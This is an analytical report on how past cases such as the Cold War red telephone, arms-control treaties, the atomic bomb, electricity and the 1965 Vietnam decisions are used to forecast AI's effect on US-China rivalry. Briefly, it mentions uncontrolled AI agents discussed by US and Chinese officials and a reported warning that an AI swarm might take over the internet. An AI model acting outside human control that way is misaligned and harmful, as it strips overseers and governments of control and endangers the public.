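# The Cold War and earlier technologies as guides to how AI will change world politics

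## Which past cases are used to forecast what AI will do to world politics?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has little history in world politics, so people who forecast its effect on relations between states look to other cases. They compare the rivalry between the United States and China with the Cold War, the building of large AI models with the project that produced the atomic bomb, and the spread of AI through economies and armies with the spread of electricity or the tank. Some of these comparisons suggest that power will shift suddenly to whoever develops the technology first, while others suggest a slow shift towards whoever uses it best.

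In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people likened it to a Cold War "red telephone". The original was a teletype link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after official messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The comparison quickly explains something unfamiliar, but it also implies a forecast that the two powers will go on competing, that the main danger between them will be an accident or a misreading, and that a direct line will keep an incident from growing into a conflict.

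There are reasons to doubt that forecast. Washington and Beijing already have crisis lines, and their record is poor. The Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera explainer, lists a presidential link agreed on in 1997 and a military one dating from 2008. American officials have complained that calls sometimes go unanswered, and after the United States shot down a suspected Chinese spy balloon in 2023, Beijing declined the US defense secretary's request for a call. The new channel would also have to deal with incidents that neither government controls, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev each commanded the missiles they were worried about. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who prepared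 the summit, discussed AI agents that nobody controls and non-state groups that use AI for cyber or biological attacks. A government may learn of such an event late, or not at all. The channel may still be worth having, since it costs little, but the 1963 line is weak evidence that it will work.

### The United States and China in late 2026

Both governments confirmed the channel, along with a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. The White House said both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin on the agreement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, kept the term "artificial intelligence". Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again on November 19 in Shenzhen,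 at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. This is the American account, given in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The two countries were still competing, and three days before the meeting the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* reported that Trump vowed in Shenzhen to block any "globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi held hands and briefly hugged, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but the disputes over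 chips and export controls remained open. A fourth meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Terms

A *historical analogy* is an inference that a present case will resemble a past one in one respect because it resembles it in others. If the past case had features A and B and outcome C, and the present case has A and B, the inference is that it will have C too. This depends on A and B having helped to cause C, which people who argue this way often leave unstated. For the red telephone, A and B are a pair of hostile powers and a technology that can do great harm, and C is a crisis that leaders resolve by talking. If C came from something else, such as each leader's firm command of his own weapons, the shared features give little reason to expect C again.

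A forecaster who distrusts single cases can use many. The *reference class* is the set of past cases to which a forecaster assigns the present one, and the *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred within that class. In the newspaper column *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood's (2026) reference class is bilateral agreements on strategic arms, such as SALT II and New START, which limited the nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. Mahmood writes that each agreement was made either between states already at parity or after one side had concluded that it could not win the competition, and that the leader never gave up its overall advantage. Mahmood therefore thinks an AI treaty between a leader and a follower would face a serious hurdle but would not be impossible.

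Finding no cases is weak evidence here, because Washington and Moscow signed only about eight such agreements between 1972 and 2010. If the true chance of the missing outcome were 30 percent each time, eight agreements in a row would still lack it about one time in seventeen (0.7 to the eighth power is 0.058). The eight were also hardly independent, since the same two states signed them all. The result also depends on which treaties are counted. Including those with more than two parties would add the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which Japan accepted roughly three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each kept.

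Most of these forecasts are about the *strategic order*, meaning the ranking of the leading states by power and the rules and expectations that govern conflict between them. These two parts can change separately. For example, a crisis hotline changes the rules but not the ranking.

A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity, keeps improving and comes to be used across most of the economy. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from its first users through an economy, an army or the world. The political scientist Michael Horowitz used both ideas in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) to argue that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile, a submarine or a tank. He illustrates why diffusion matters with the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 and at first saw it as a base for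 planes that would spot targets for battleships. The Japanese and American navies transformed naval warfare by using it as a mobile airfield.

### Four uses of an analogy

People use analogies to describe, forecast, recommend and persuade, and an analogy that is good enough for one purpose may be useless for another. Description needs the least similarity between the two cases. The phrase "red telephone" gives newspaper readers a rough idea of what the new channel is, even if nobody ever answers a call on it. A forecast needs more, because the outcomes must also be similar. Mahmood's argument from arms control is a forecast of this kind.

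A recommendation needs both a forecast and a judgement about what one's own side wants. Horowitz reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, reasoned this way when he argued that the United States needed a national strategy for AI, as it had for space technology in the Cold War. Mahmood describes a more ambitious plan. By some estimates American AI labs are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and US policymakers want to extend this lead to as much as two years before they negotiate, because they believe China would then take a deal soon rather than a more lopsided one later. Mahmood's column gives no source for these figures or for the policymakers' view. If its history is right, the cases in which the weaker side gave in support the plan, but the cases of parity suggest that a government that wanted a treaty above all might do better to let its rival catch up. The choice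 depends on whether Washington values the treaty or the lead more, so the historical record cannot settle it.

Politicians also use past cases to persuade. When Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, repeated the phrase "Sputnik moment" about the Chinese model DeepSeek in January 2025, he was calling for a response. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) argues that officials use claims about an AI race to authorize spending, restrictions and new institutions, and that people then cite these measures as proof that the race exists. If that is right, a popular analogy can make itself partly true, and its later success as a forecast would be poor evidence that it fitted in the first place.

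### The main precedents

The table lists what people who cite each precedent usually expect of AI. These are predictions by analogy, and a historian might dispute several of them.

| Precedent | Who gains | How fast | With what danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War (about 1947–1991) | Two superpowers pull away from all other states; neither beats the other for a long time | Decades of rivalry, with crises that last days | Escalation by accident or misreading, which deterrence, treaties and crisis lines hold in check |
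| Manhattan Project and atomic bomb (1942–1949) | The state that finishes first, but not for long: the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after Hiroshima | About three years from the start of the project to the first use | A hurried race, then weapons that can destroy a city in one blow |
| Sputnik (1957) | The challenger gains prestige; the leader answers with money and new agencies, and recovers | Alarm within days, recovery over about a decade | Panic, and heavy spending to close a gap that may not exist |
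| Electricity (from the 1880s) | Countries whose firms and workers adopt it widely, whoever invented it | Several decades | Slow decline for countries that adopt late; little risk of sudden war |
| Industrial revolutions (from about 1760 and about 1870) | Countries that lead the new industries: Britain first, later Germany and the United States | Half a century or more | Conquest of states without industry, and war between rising and established powers |
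| Earlier "revolutionary" weapons (machine gun, tank, aircraft carrier) | The armed force that reorganizes around the weapon, often not its inventor | A few years to a few decades | Leaders who misjudge the next war and get a stalemate or a defeat |

The same past case can support opposite predictions, depending on how far the technology has spread. In Horowitz's account, the machine gun helped the attacker when only one side had it. Once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped create the trench stalemate of the First World War.

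Horowitz's comparison of AI with electricity similarly supports different forecasts of who will gain, depending on how easily others can copy the technology. If private companies keep driving progress and armies can adapt their products, military AI will spread quickly and its first users will keep little advantage. Horowitz likens this to the competition in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. If the most important military uses need separate defence research, they will be harder to copy. High computing costs could also shut out all but the wealthiest countries and companies. In either case, the existing powers, including China and the United States, could pull further ahead.

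### Two disputes

Much of the disagreement in this field is about which precedent fits, and the answer depends on what one measures. Bessent told Axios, Brown's outlet, that Chinese models that anyone can download and adapt are 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones. In November he said Chinese chipmaking was "probably many years behind", and Mahmood puts China's own production of AI computing power at around 4 percent of America's. If one compares models, the two countries look nearly equal and the technology crosses borders as easily as a file, which is nothing like the early years of the atomic bomb. The bomb becomes a plausible comparison again if one compares chips, a scarce ingredient that export controls might keep from a rival. The choice of measure also decides whether Mahmood's rule about treaties between equals applies. Bessent's numbers are weak evidence because they are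 an official's rough remarks in defence of a policy, but the gap between the two measures is large enough to matter even if both are somewhat off.

The second dispute is about how quickly AI will change the strategic order. Most of the cases in the table suggest that such changes take decades. Armies, companies and ministries have to reorganize before they can benefit from a new technology, and they reorganize slowly. The case for change within a few years relies less on precedent than on AI's new ability to do AI research. Each advance might speed up the next, causing progress to accelerate sharply, a prospect that forecasters call an intelligence explosion. Some people close to the technology already think in terms of months. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he feared an AI swarm might be capable of taking over the entire internet within six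 to twelve months, according to the Dominican Republic Post.

Amodei's warning is about what a system could do, which does not by itself show how the ranking of states would change. A dangerous capability could arrive in months and leave that ranking unchanged, for instance if rivals acquired it soon afterwards. Horowitz's article has the opposite weakness. It covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as playing the board game Go, which he expected to matter most for armies over the following two decades. The uncontrolled agents on the agenda in September 2026 differ from such systems. His evidence on how slowly armed forces absorb inventions is still relevant, but his choice of reference class is now less suitable.

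The plan for a two-year American lead depends on this second dispute. If AI moves as slowly as electricity did, a two-year lead is trivial. The plan makes sense only if AI moves about as fast as the atomic bomb did. That precedent is awkward for the plan's supporters, because the United States had the bomb to itself for four years and could not stop the Soviet Union from building one.

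## How well have historical analogies served forecasters and strategists?

Leaders have relied on precedents like these before, and the results that historians can now judge are poor. In one of the best-documented cases, the American decision to fight in Vietnam, officials compared several precedents and rejected the one whose outcome was most like that of their own war. Experiments suggest that analogies can improve forecasts if people carefully compare more than one, but these experiments did not test forecasts of how a new technology would change world politics over decades.

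### How people choose a precedent

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people learn most from events they lived through early in adult life, or that had large consequences for their country. They pay more attention to what happened than to why. A leader who saw a policy fail will therefore tend to avoid it, even when the cause of the failure is absent.

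Something similar may be happening with AI. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the nuclear analogy trap"), point out that many of the scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons, including Horowitz, had spent years studying nuclear weapons. They also argue that people class the two technologies together because each stands out from the others of its time, which doesn't mean they are alike in other ways.

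In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, proposed a remedy for misleading analogies. Before settling on a precedent, officials should separate what they know about the present case from what they only presume, then list how the two cases are alike and how they differ. One of their cautionary examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, health officials recalled the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford's government set out to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated. No epidemic came, and the government stopped the programme after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis. Neustadt and May chose their cases for teaching, so the cases cannot show how often analogies mislead. Ford may also have been right to prepare, given what he knew.

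### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu in 1965

In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used interviews and declassified documents to study how three precedents affected American choices in Vietnam. He argues that leaders use analogies to think as well as to justify themselves. An analogy can help them define a situation, judge the stakes, find a response, and assess whether that response is morally right, how likely it is to work, and how dangerous it is.

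The three precedents supported different conclusions. In the Korean War (1950–1953), American-led forces kept the communist North from conquering the South, but China entered the war when those forces advanced towards its border. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and he went to war a year later anyway. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese communist forces captured a French garrison, and France soon gave up its war in Indochina.

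| Precedent | What Vietnam was | What to do | Chance of success | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | An attack on the South, directed from outside | Send troops, but keep the war limited | Good | China joins the war |
| Munich | An early step in a wider expansion | Resist now | Little guidance | A world war later, if nobody resists |
| Dien Bien Phu | A nationalist struggle against a Western army | Cut losses and negotiate | Poor | A long war that the public stops supporting |

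In the last days of June 1965, President Lyndon Johnson was close to deciding whether to raise American strength in Vietnam from 70,000 troops to more than 200,000. George Ball, the under secretary of state, warned his colleagues that the United States might repeat the French experience there, according to the text of the Pentagon Papers on the website Famous Trials.

In *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965*, a memo dated June 30, 1965 (reproduced on the website Digital History), national security adviser McGeorge Bundy concluded that the two situations were "not fundamentally analogous". France had been a colonial power trying to restore its rule, whereas South Vietnamese governments had asked for American help. The French were divided at home, but 62 percent of Americans approved of how Johnson was handling the crisis. By Bundy's figures, the French side had fielded 470,000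 men against 350,000 opponents, while the Americans and South Vietnamese had 320,000 against at most 194,000.

Bundy compared France after seven years of war with the United States near the start of its own. He gave little thought to what seven years of fighting might do to American opinion, and by 1968 a majority of Americans polled by Gallup said that sending troops had been a mistake. His count of enemy troops also left out North Vietnam's regular army of over 300,000, which he mentioned separately. With that army included, the communist side was larger. Bundy had listed similarities and differences much as Neustadt and May would later advise, but still drew the wrong conclusion.

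The U.S. State Department's *Notes of Meeting* shows that all three precedents came up at the White House on July 21. Henry Cabot Lodge, whom Johnson was sending back to Saigon as ambassador, thought staying out would make a third world war more likely and compared doing so to "our indolence at Munich". Ball asked whether the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, might avoid large battles, as they had against the French. General Earle Wheeler agreed they might, but expected constant pressure to force them to fight somewhere. Ball also cited Korea as a warning and showed Johnson a chart of casualties and public support during that war.

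A week later Johnson announced that he would send more troops. In Khong's account, the Korean analogy influenced him most. The Munich analogy can explain why Johnson thought he had to fight, but it would also have justified a much harsher war. The Korean analogy can explain both why he fought and the limits he set. A Kirkus review of Geoffrey Wawro's history of the Vietnam War similarly links Johnson's refusal to invade North Vietnam to China's entry into the Korean War.

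There is some reason to doubt that the Korean analogy persuaded Johnson to enter the war. When he asked on July 21 whether leaving Vietnam would be like leaving Korea, Bundy (probably McGeorge, though his brother William was also there) replied that the cases were not analogous, because Korea had had a settled status quo. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, expected South Vietnam's prime minister to fall soon, and Johnson worried about breaking "the word of three presidents". Men who expected so little could have chosen war to protect American credibility, even without Korea as a precedent. Khong therefore explains the limits of the war more convincingly than the decision to enter it.

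Ball correctly predicted a long war with a "messy conclusion" at best. Lawrence, in *Book Review Roundtable*, writes that most academic historians think the United States had no meaningful chance of winning, though a small group disagrees. The French precedent was a better guide to the outcome than to how it would come about, since American troops never suffered a defeat like Dien Bien Phu. Ball's success is also weak evidence for his method, because with three precedents under discussion, one was likely to look good afterwards.

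The officials who relied on the Korean analogy may have understood the Korean War correctly. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that the major communist powers directed that war, while the conflict in Vietnam had local roots. If so, the officials' mistake was to assume that the Vietnam War had the same cause. Vietnam later became a precedent itself, and a book review from Air University describes its influence on presidents' decisions about war from the Gulf to Afghanistan.

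### The histories behind strategic stability

John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who attended the July meeting, was a friend and protégé of the economist Thomas Schelling. His plans for bombing North Vietnam applied Schelling's idea that measured attacks could send signals and change an enemy's behaviour. Schelling is better known for helping to develop the theory of strategic stability, which many analysts now use to assess military AI. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) says he thinks this theory grew out of bad, simplified histories of how earlier wars began.

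*Strategic stability* means that rivals have little incentive to strike first, to escalate or, in broader definitions, to race. If two nuclear powers could each destroy the other's weapons by attacking first, each would have a reason to attack in a crisis, if only from fear that the other was about to. If both could retaliate after any attack, neither would gain by going first. Schelling and his colleagues therefore wanted both sides to have weapons that could survive an attack. They also opposed missile defences, which might weaken the other side's ability to retaliate.

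According to the theory, weapons and military timetables can cause a war that no government wants. Strategists in the 1950s thought they had seen something like this at Pearl Harbor, which they remembered as an attack without warning. Gavin replies that the Roosevelt administration had been demanding that Japan give up its conquests in China and Southeast Asia and leave its alliance with Germany and Italy. All sides understood that these demands made war very likely. The location of the attack surprised Washington, which had thought the Philippines a more likely target, but the administration had good reason to expect a war.

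The strategists' other main example was July 1914. In their version, Europe's armies depended on rapid mobilization, so each country's preparations forced its rivals to follow, and a local crisis became a world war nobody wanted. Gavin writes that most historians now think governments brought about the war through deliberate political choices. He also doubts that arms races cause wars by themselves. If he is right, the Cold War strategists people now consult about AI relied on doubtful analogies themselves.

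Gavin adds that Schelling had two conflicting aims, to use the risk of nuclear war as leverage and to reduce that risk. In July 1961, when the Soviet Union was threatening West Berlin, President John F. Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling proposed using nuclear weapons as signals. Each detonation would raise the risk for Moscow, and destroying the target would be incidental. Paul Nitze, a defense official under Kennedy, later pointed out that if the United States used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and at some point somebody would decide to launch a full first strike. Around the time of the memo, Schelling also published a book with Morton Halperin on how to reduce the danger of a war that neither side wanted.

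American commitments in Europe made the conflict hard to avoid. West Germany had no nuclear weapons and relied on American ones, so it had to believe that Washington would use them on its behalf, even at the risk of losing American cities. To make that believable, the United States wanted some nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union, so it never fully accepted that each side should be equally vulnerable. If it had, West Germany might have sought its own bomb, and Moscow might have gone to war to prevent that.

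Gavin also disputes the usual account of *détente*, the easing of tension between the superpowers. That account gives much of the credit to the 1972 treaties limiting missile defences and long-range missiles. Gavin dates the important settlement to 1963, when Washington committed to keeping West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons and Moscow stopped pressing its demands over West Berlin. The United States then had an overwhelming lead in nuclear weapons, which is dangerous according to stability theory.

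Relations got worse after 1972. Both sides accepted the limits on numbers but competed in accuracy, mobility and stealth. The United States spent heavily on the MX and Trident D-5 missiles and the B-1 bomber. Soviet generals who disliked the treaties pressed the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to deploy the new SS-20 missile against Western Europe, which led to the last great superpower crisis of the Cold War. Gavin does not blame the treaties for the decline of détente, but he argues that peace depends on political agreements and that governments should reach these before trying to limit weapons. This would suggest that an understanding between the United States and China about Taiwan would do more for peace than an agreement about AI.

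### What a defender of the theory can answer

In a 2013 foreword that Gavin quotes, Schelling defended the theory. He recalled that "we all knew what was meant by stability" and called the policies that followed from it "sensible, simple, and effective". Gavin is right that strategists have never agreed on a single definition of stability, but the core of the theory does not depend on one, or on the example of Pearl Harbor. If missiles can cross the world in half an hour and destroy other missiles on the ground, both sides have a reason to launch quickly.

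Pearl Harbor supports the theory in one respect. Gavin accepts that the attack achieved tactical surprise. A country that keeps its nuclear bombers in the open on a few bases might lose a war through tactical surprise alone, even if its leaders had expected war for months. Gavin claims that mobilization schedules and military technology did not alone determine the outcome in 1914. They could still have shortened the time for diplomacy, and nuclear missiles would shorten it much further.

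The argument from détente is less convincing than it looks, because the settlement of 1963 came only months after the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, but was unwilling to risk losing even a few American cities. If that was enough to deter him, the two sides were already vulnerable enough to deter each other, and this may have helped them to settle. Gavin himself calls the American lead only "potentially militarily meaningful".

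Gavin's alternative also relies heavily on one case, the settlement over Berlin and West Germany. It assumes that governments control their weapons and use them for political ends, which would not be true of uncontrolled AI agents. His criticism is strongest against the claim that great wars often begin by accident, for which he finds little evidence. The theory still describes a real danger. But the absence of a nuclear war doesn't prove that the theory prevented one, since nobody knows what would have happened without it.

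### Tests of forecasting by analogy

Historians study famous decisions, and often famous disasters, so their cases are a poor measure of how well analogies usually work. Green and Armstrong measured success rates in an experiment, which they report in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007) and, in more detail, in a longer working paper, *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004). They asked experts to predict the outcomes of eight real conflicts, all obscure or disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and one country's threat to bomb its neighbour's new dam. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes to choose from, and random guesses would have been right 28 percent of the time on average.

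Some experts only made a prediction. Others first described as many similar cases as they could. They listed how each case resembled the conflict and how it differed, rated the similarity from 0 to 10, and noted which outcome the case implied. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome implied by the highest-rated case as the forecast, even if the expert expected a different one.

| Source of the forecast | Correct (percent) | Number of forecasts |
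|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 28 | – |
| Experts without the method | 32 | 106 |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46 | 97 |
| – who gave one analogy | 38 | 53 |
| – who gave two or more | 56 | 44 |
| – who gave two or more and knew the closest one at first hand | 60 | 23 |

The number of analogies seems to matter a good deal. Experts who could think of no analogies when Green and Armstrong asked for them were right 34 percent of the time, so having a single analogy was barely better than having none. Many arguments about AI and world politics rely on a single precedent. The experts were also not very good at using their own analogies. In 22 cases they predicted something other than what their analogies implied, and they were right in 25 percent of those cases, while the mechanical rule would have been right in 45 percent.

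These results are promising, but two conflicts, the one over the dam and a pay dispute in professional sport, account for about three quarters of the total gain. Without them, structured analogies score 36 percent and unaided experts 31 percent. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the two methods at random. Structured analogies took more effort, so the people who completed the task may have been more careful or better informed, and those who could recall several cases may have been better forecasters anyway. Later researchers have applied the approach to new subjects. For example, *Forecasting effectiveness of policy implementation strategies* applies it to government policy, using people with moderate expertise, but does not repeat the original test.

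Experience did not make up for the lack of a method. In Green and Armstrong's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), students were right 29 percent of the time on the same eight conflicts, almost as often as the experts. Experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less. Green and Armstrong also asked some students to imagine 100 similar situations and estimate how often each outcome would occur. Students' forecasts were correct 33 percent of the time with or without this exercise. The students had no real cases to count, so the result does not show that actual base rates are useless.

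The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political forecasts on a much larger scale. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he scored more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts, collected over nearly two decades. He called those who explained most events by one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". The foxes were more accurate, and more inclined to look for evidence against a tempting analogy. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own fields. They sometimes foresaw a dramatic change that others missed, but they also raised many false alarms.

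Tetlock found that experts also have ways of avoiding concluding that they were wrong. One is to say that the event is still coming and only the date was off. People on either side of the dispute about AI's speed could say this for years, so it is important that they give dates in advance.

### Forecasts that run for decades

Experts in the experiment on structured analogies had to predict how a conflict would end, but not when. The experiment therefore did not test how well analogies help people predict the speed of change, which is the main question about AI and the strategic order.

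Analogies can help with timing if there are enough close cases. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team expected to take 18 to 30 months to design a school curriculum in Israel. When Kahneman asked an experienced colleague how similar teams had done, the colleague recalled that about 40 percent had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Forecasters can't make the same comparison for machines that do AI research, because there are no earlier cases of such machines changing the balance of power.

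A 2023 analysis by Tetlock and colleagues provides a little evidence on very long forecasts. It covered forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997, some of them looking 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Both kinds of change are slow and rare. The result is some comfort to people who expect AI to change world politics slowly, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

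A precedent can also have too short a record to be reliable. When American regulators approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, they relied on the example of Milford Haven, a port in Wales. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. People who take the Cold War as proof that rivals can live safely with a dangerous technology may be making the same mistake. For 77 years, more than one country has had nuclear weapons. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period would still have been 46 percent.

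## Does the Cold War describe the rivalry between the United States and China over AI?

People who speak of a new cold war between the United States and China often do not say how they expect it to resemble the first. Some mean only that two hostile powers will compete for decades. Others expect the world to split into two camps, or one of the powers to collapse as the Soviet Union did. The evidence supports some of these forecasts much better than others.

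### The case for the analogy

*The New Cold War*, a 2021 essay by the American historians Brands and Gaddis, distinguishes *a* cold war from *the* Cold War. A cold war is any long international rivalry, whether or not it ends in fighting, and the two historians think the United States and China are plainly in one. The Cold War was a particular struggle over particular issues, such as the balance of power after the Second World War, and the historians do not expect it to be repeated. The claim that the two countries are in a cold war in this broad sense is hard to dispute, but we can predict little from it.

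The historian Niall Ferguson has argued since 2019 that a second Cold War is under way. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, restrained only by money and physical limits.

The political scientist Øystein Tunsjø rejects the objection that China is too weak to be compared to the Soviet Union, because the Soviet Union was also much weaker than the United States. In his view, the Cold War was a contest between two powers because the second was far ahead of the third, and China now has a similar lead over every country below it. Christensen (2020), in *No New Cold War*, partly accepts this argument but rejects the analogy as a whole. AI fits Tunsjø's description well. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* cites an estimate that the United States hosts roughly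 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for all other countries.

The political systems are hostile too, as even some critics of the analogy concede. Westad's *The Sources of Chinese Conduct* (2019) finds that the Chinese Communist Party's internal warnings about the United States strikingly resemble Soviet propaganda of the late 1940s. Supply chains are also separating. Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips, much as the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. China can apply pressure too. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* discusses a June 2025 speech in which US Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

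Some Chinese scholars expect the contest between the United States and China to be at least as serious as the Cold War. Wang (2021), of Peking University, wrote in *The Plot Against China* that it might be longer, broader and more intense.

Forecasters most need to know why the Cold War never became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union, and Brands and Gaddis offer several reasons. Leaders on both sides remembered the Second World War and did not want a third. Each side also believed that time favored it, because Washington expected the Soviet system to decay if the West contained it, and Stalin expected the capitalist countries to fight one another. Nuclear weapons then made it hard for anyone to be optimistic about how a war would end.

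Of these conditions, only the nuclear one clearly still holds. China has fought no significant war since its brief invasion of Vietnam in 1979, and few people anywhere remember the Second World War. Mao was prepared to wait a hundred years for Taiwan, but Xi has ruled out passing the problem from generation to generation. AI could make both governments more impatient, because a government that believes its rival is about to gain a permanent lead will not want to wait. The long peace of the Cold War is therefore less reassuring the faster one expects AI to change the strategic order.

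### The case against

Westad's main objection is that China does not want what the Soviet Union wanted. Soviet leaders believed that communism would not be safe until capitalism had lost everywhere. The Chinese party is nationalist and wants to stay in power and dominate its region, which it can do without bringing down the American system. Westad also thinks conflict between the United States and China would now give other powers room to catch up instead of dividing the world in two. He concluded in 2019 that the risk of immediate war was lower than in the late 1940s and the odds of limited cooperation were higher. But he estimated that China's economy, relative to America's, was two or three times as strong as the Soviet economy had been.

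Christensen, a political scientist who worked on China policy at the US State Department, names three elements of the Cold War that the US-China rivalry lacks: a worldwide ideological struggle, separate economic blocs, and opposing alliances. Together these turned local quarrels into superpower conflicts, including the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Ideology gave each side friends and enemies in distant countries, alliances committed the superpowers to defend those friends, and the two economies were so separate that a break would do little economic harm. Christensen adds that no government can create such a system alone, because many other countries must be willing to join. When Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called for a new alliance of democracies against China in July 2020, Christensen predicted that few countries would follow.

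Melvyn Leffler, a historian of the early Cold War, argued in *The Atlantic* in 2019 that the conflict arose from unusual conditions after 1945 that do not exist today. These included the defeat of Germany and Japan, which left a power vacuum at both ends of Eurasia, and the appeal of communism in ruined or newly independent countries.

These arguments weaken the forecast that the world will split into two camps, but they give less reassurance about war. Five years after his first essay, Westad (2024) compared the United States and China with Britain and Germany before the First World War in *Sleepwalking Toward War*. The American Spectator's *US vs. China* reports that he sees similar pressures from economics, geography and ideology, though he attributes the outbreak of war in 1914 to the decisions of individuals. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war, so someone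 who rejects the Cold War analogy because of trade may end up with a precedent that ended far worse.

The political scientist Joseph Nye distrusted that comparison too. In The Strategist's *China and America are not destined for war* (2023), he warned that people who think a conflict is inevitable can help cause it. He also pointed out that relations between Washington and Beijing had gone through many phases, which made "enduring rivalry" a misleading name for them.

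*The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry*, from the US Institute of Peace, describes two ways the analogy might mislead leaders. Because the superpowers never fought each other directly, leaders may be too confident that Washington and Beijing can also keep a crisis under control. Like Cuba in the Cold War, Taiwan lies about 90 miles from a hostile great power and has the protection of that power's main rival. But Cuba was a distant ally for Moscow, and the tension there eased after 1962, whereas Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory and the dispute has lasted for decades. The analogy may also lead both sides to see the contest as one that only one of them can survive. Americans may hope for a victory like that of 1991, while Chinese leaders, who have studied the Soviet collapse closely, may conclude that Washington wants to overthrow them.

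The paper offers little evidence for false confidence. It reports that Chinese leaders are very sure they can control escalation, but it attributes this to how they think they have handled crises since 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. That confidence has little to do with the Cold War. The worry about total victory is better supported, because prominent Americans have explicitly called for victory over China and Xi has lectured his party on why the Soviet Communist Party fell.

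### The two rivalries compared

The table compares the features that matter most for AI. The trade figures cover goods only.

| Feature | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | About $4.5 billion in 1979, roughly 1 percent of US trade | $659 billion in 2018, 16 percent of US trade; about $415 billion in 2025 |
| Ideology | Each side hoped to see the other's system disappear, and backed parties and rebels abroad | Opposed systems, but Beijing mostly defends its own rule and its territorial claims |
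| Alliances | NATO against the Warsaw Pact | The United States has many allies, most of which trade heavily with China; China's only formal ally is North Korea |
| Private firms | Contractors worked to government orders, and governments owned the decisive weapons | Firms own the leading models and most of the data centres |
| Third countries | Many joined a bloc; others stayed non-aligned and took aid from both | Many buy from both; very few could build leading models alone |
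| Spread of the technology | Bombs needed scarce material and large secret plants | Anyone can copy a published model, but few can make the chips |

Trade is the clearest difference from the Cold War, though it is shrinking. The United States and the Soviet Union bought so little from each other that neither could do much harm by stopping. When President Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, Moscow bought from Argentina and others. China and the United States can do each other serious damage by withholding chips or rare earths. This gives both a reason for restraint, but also a reason to become independent as soon as they can. American trade with China fell by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, after a sharp rise in tariffs. Chinese students have also come to America in large numbers, while Soviet students were always rare there. ChinaFile's *Is this the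 Beginning of a New Cold War?* counted more than 363,000 Chinese students at American colleges in 2017–2018.

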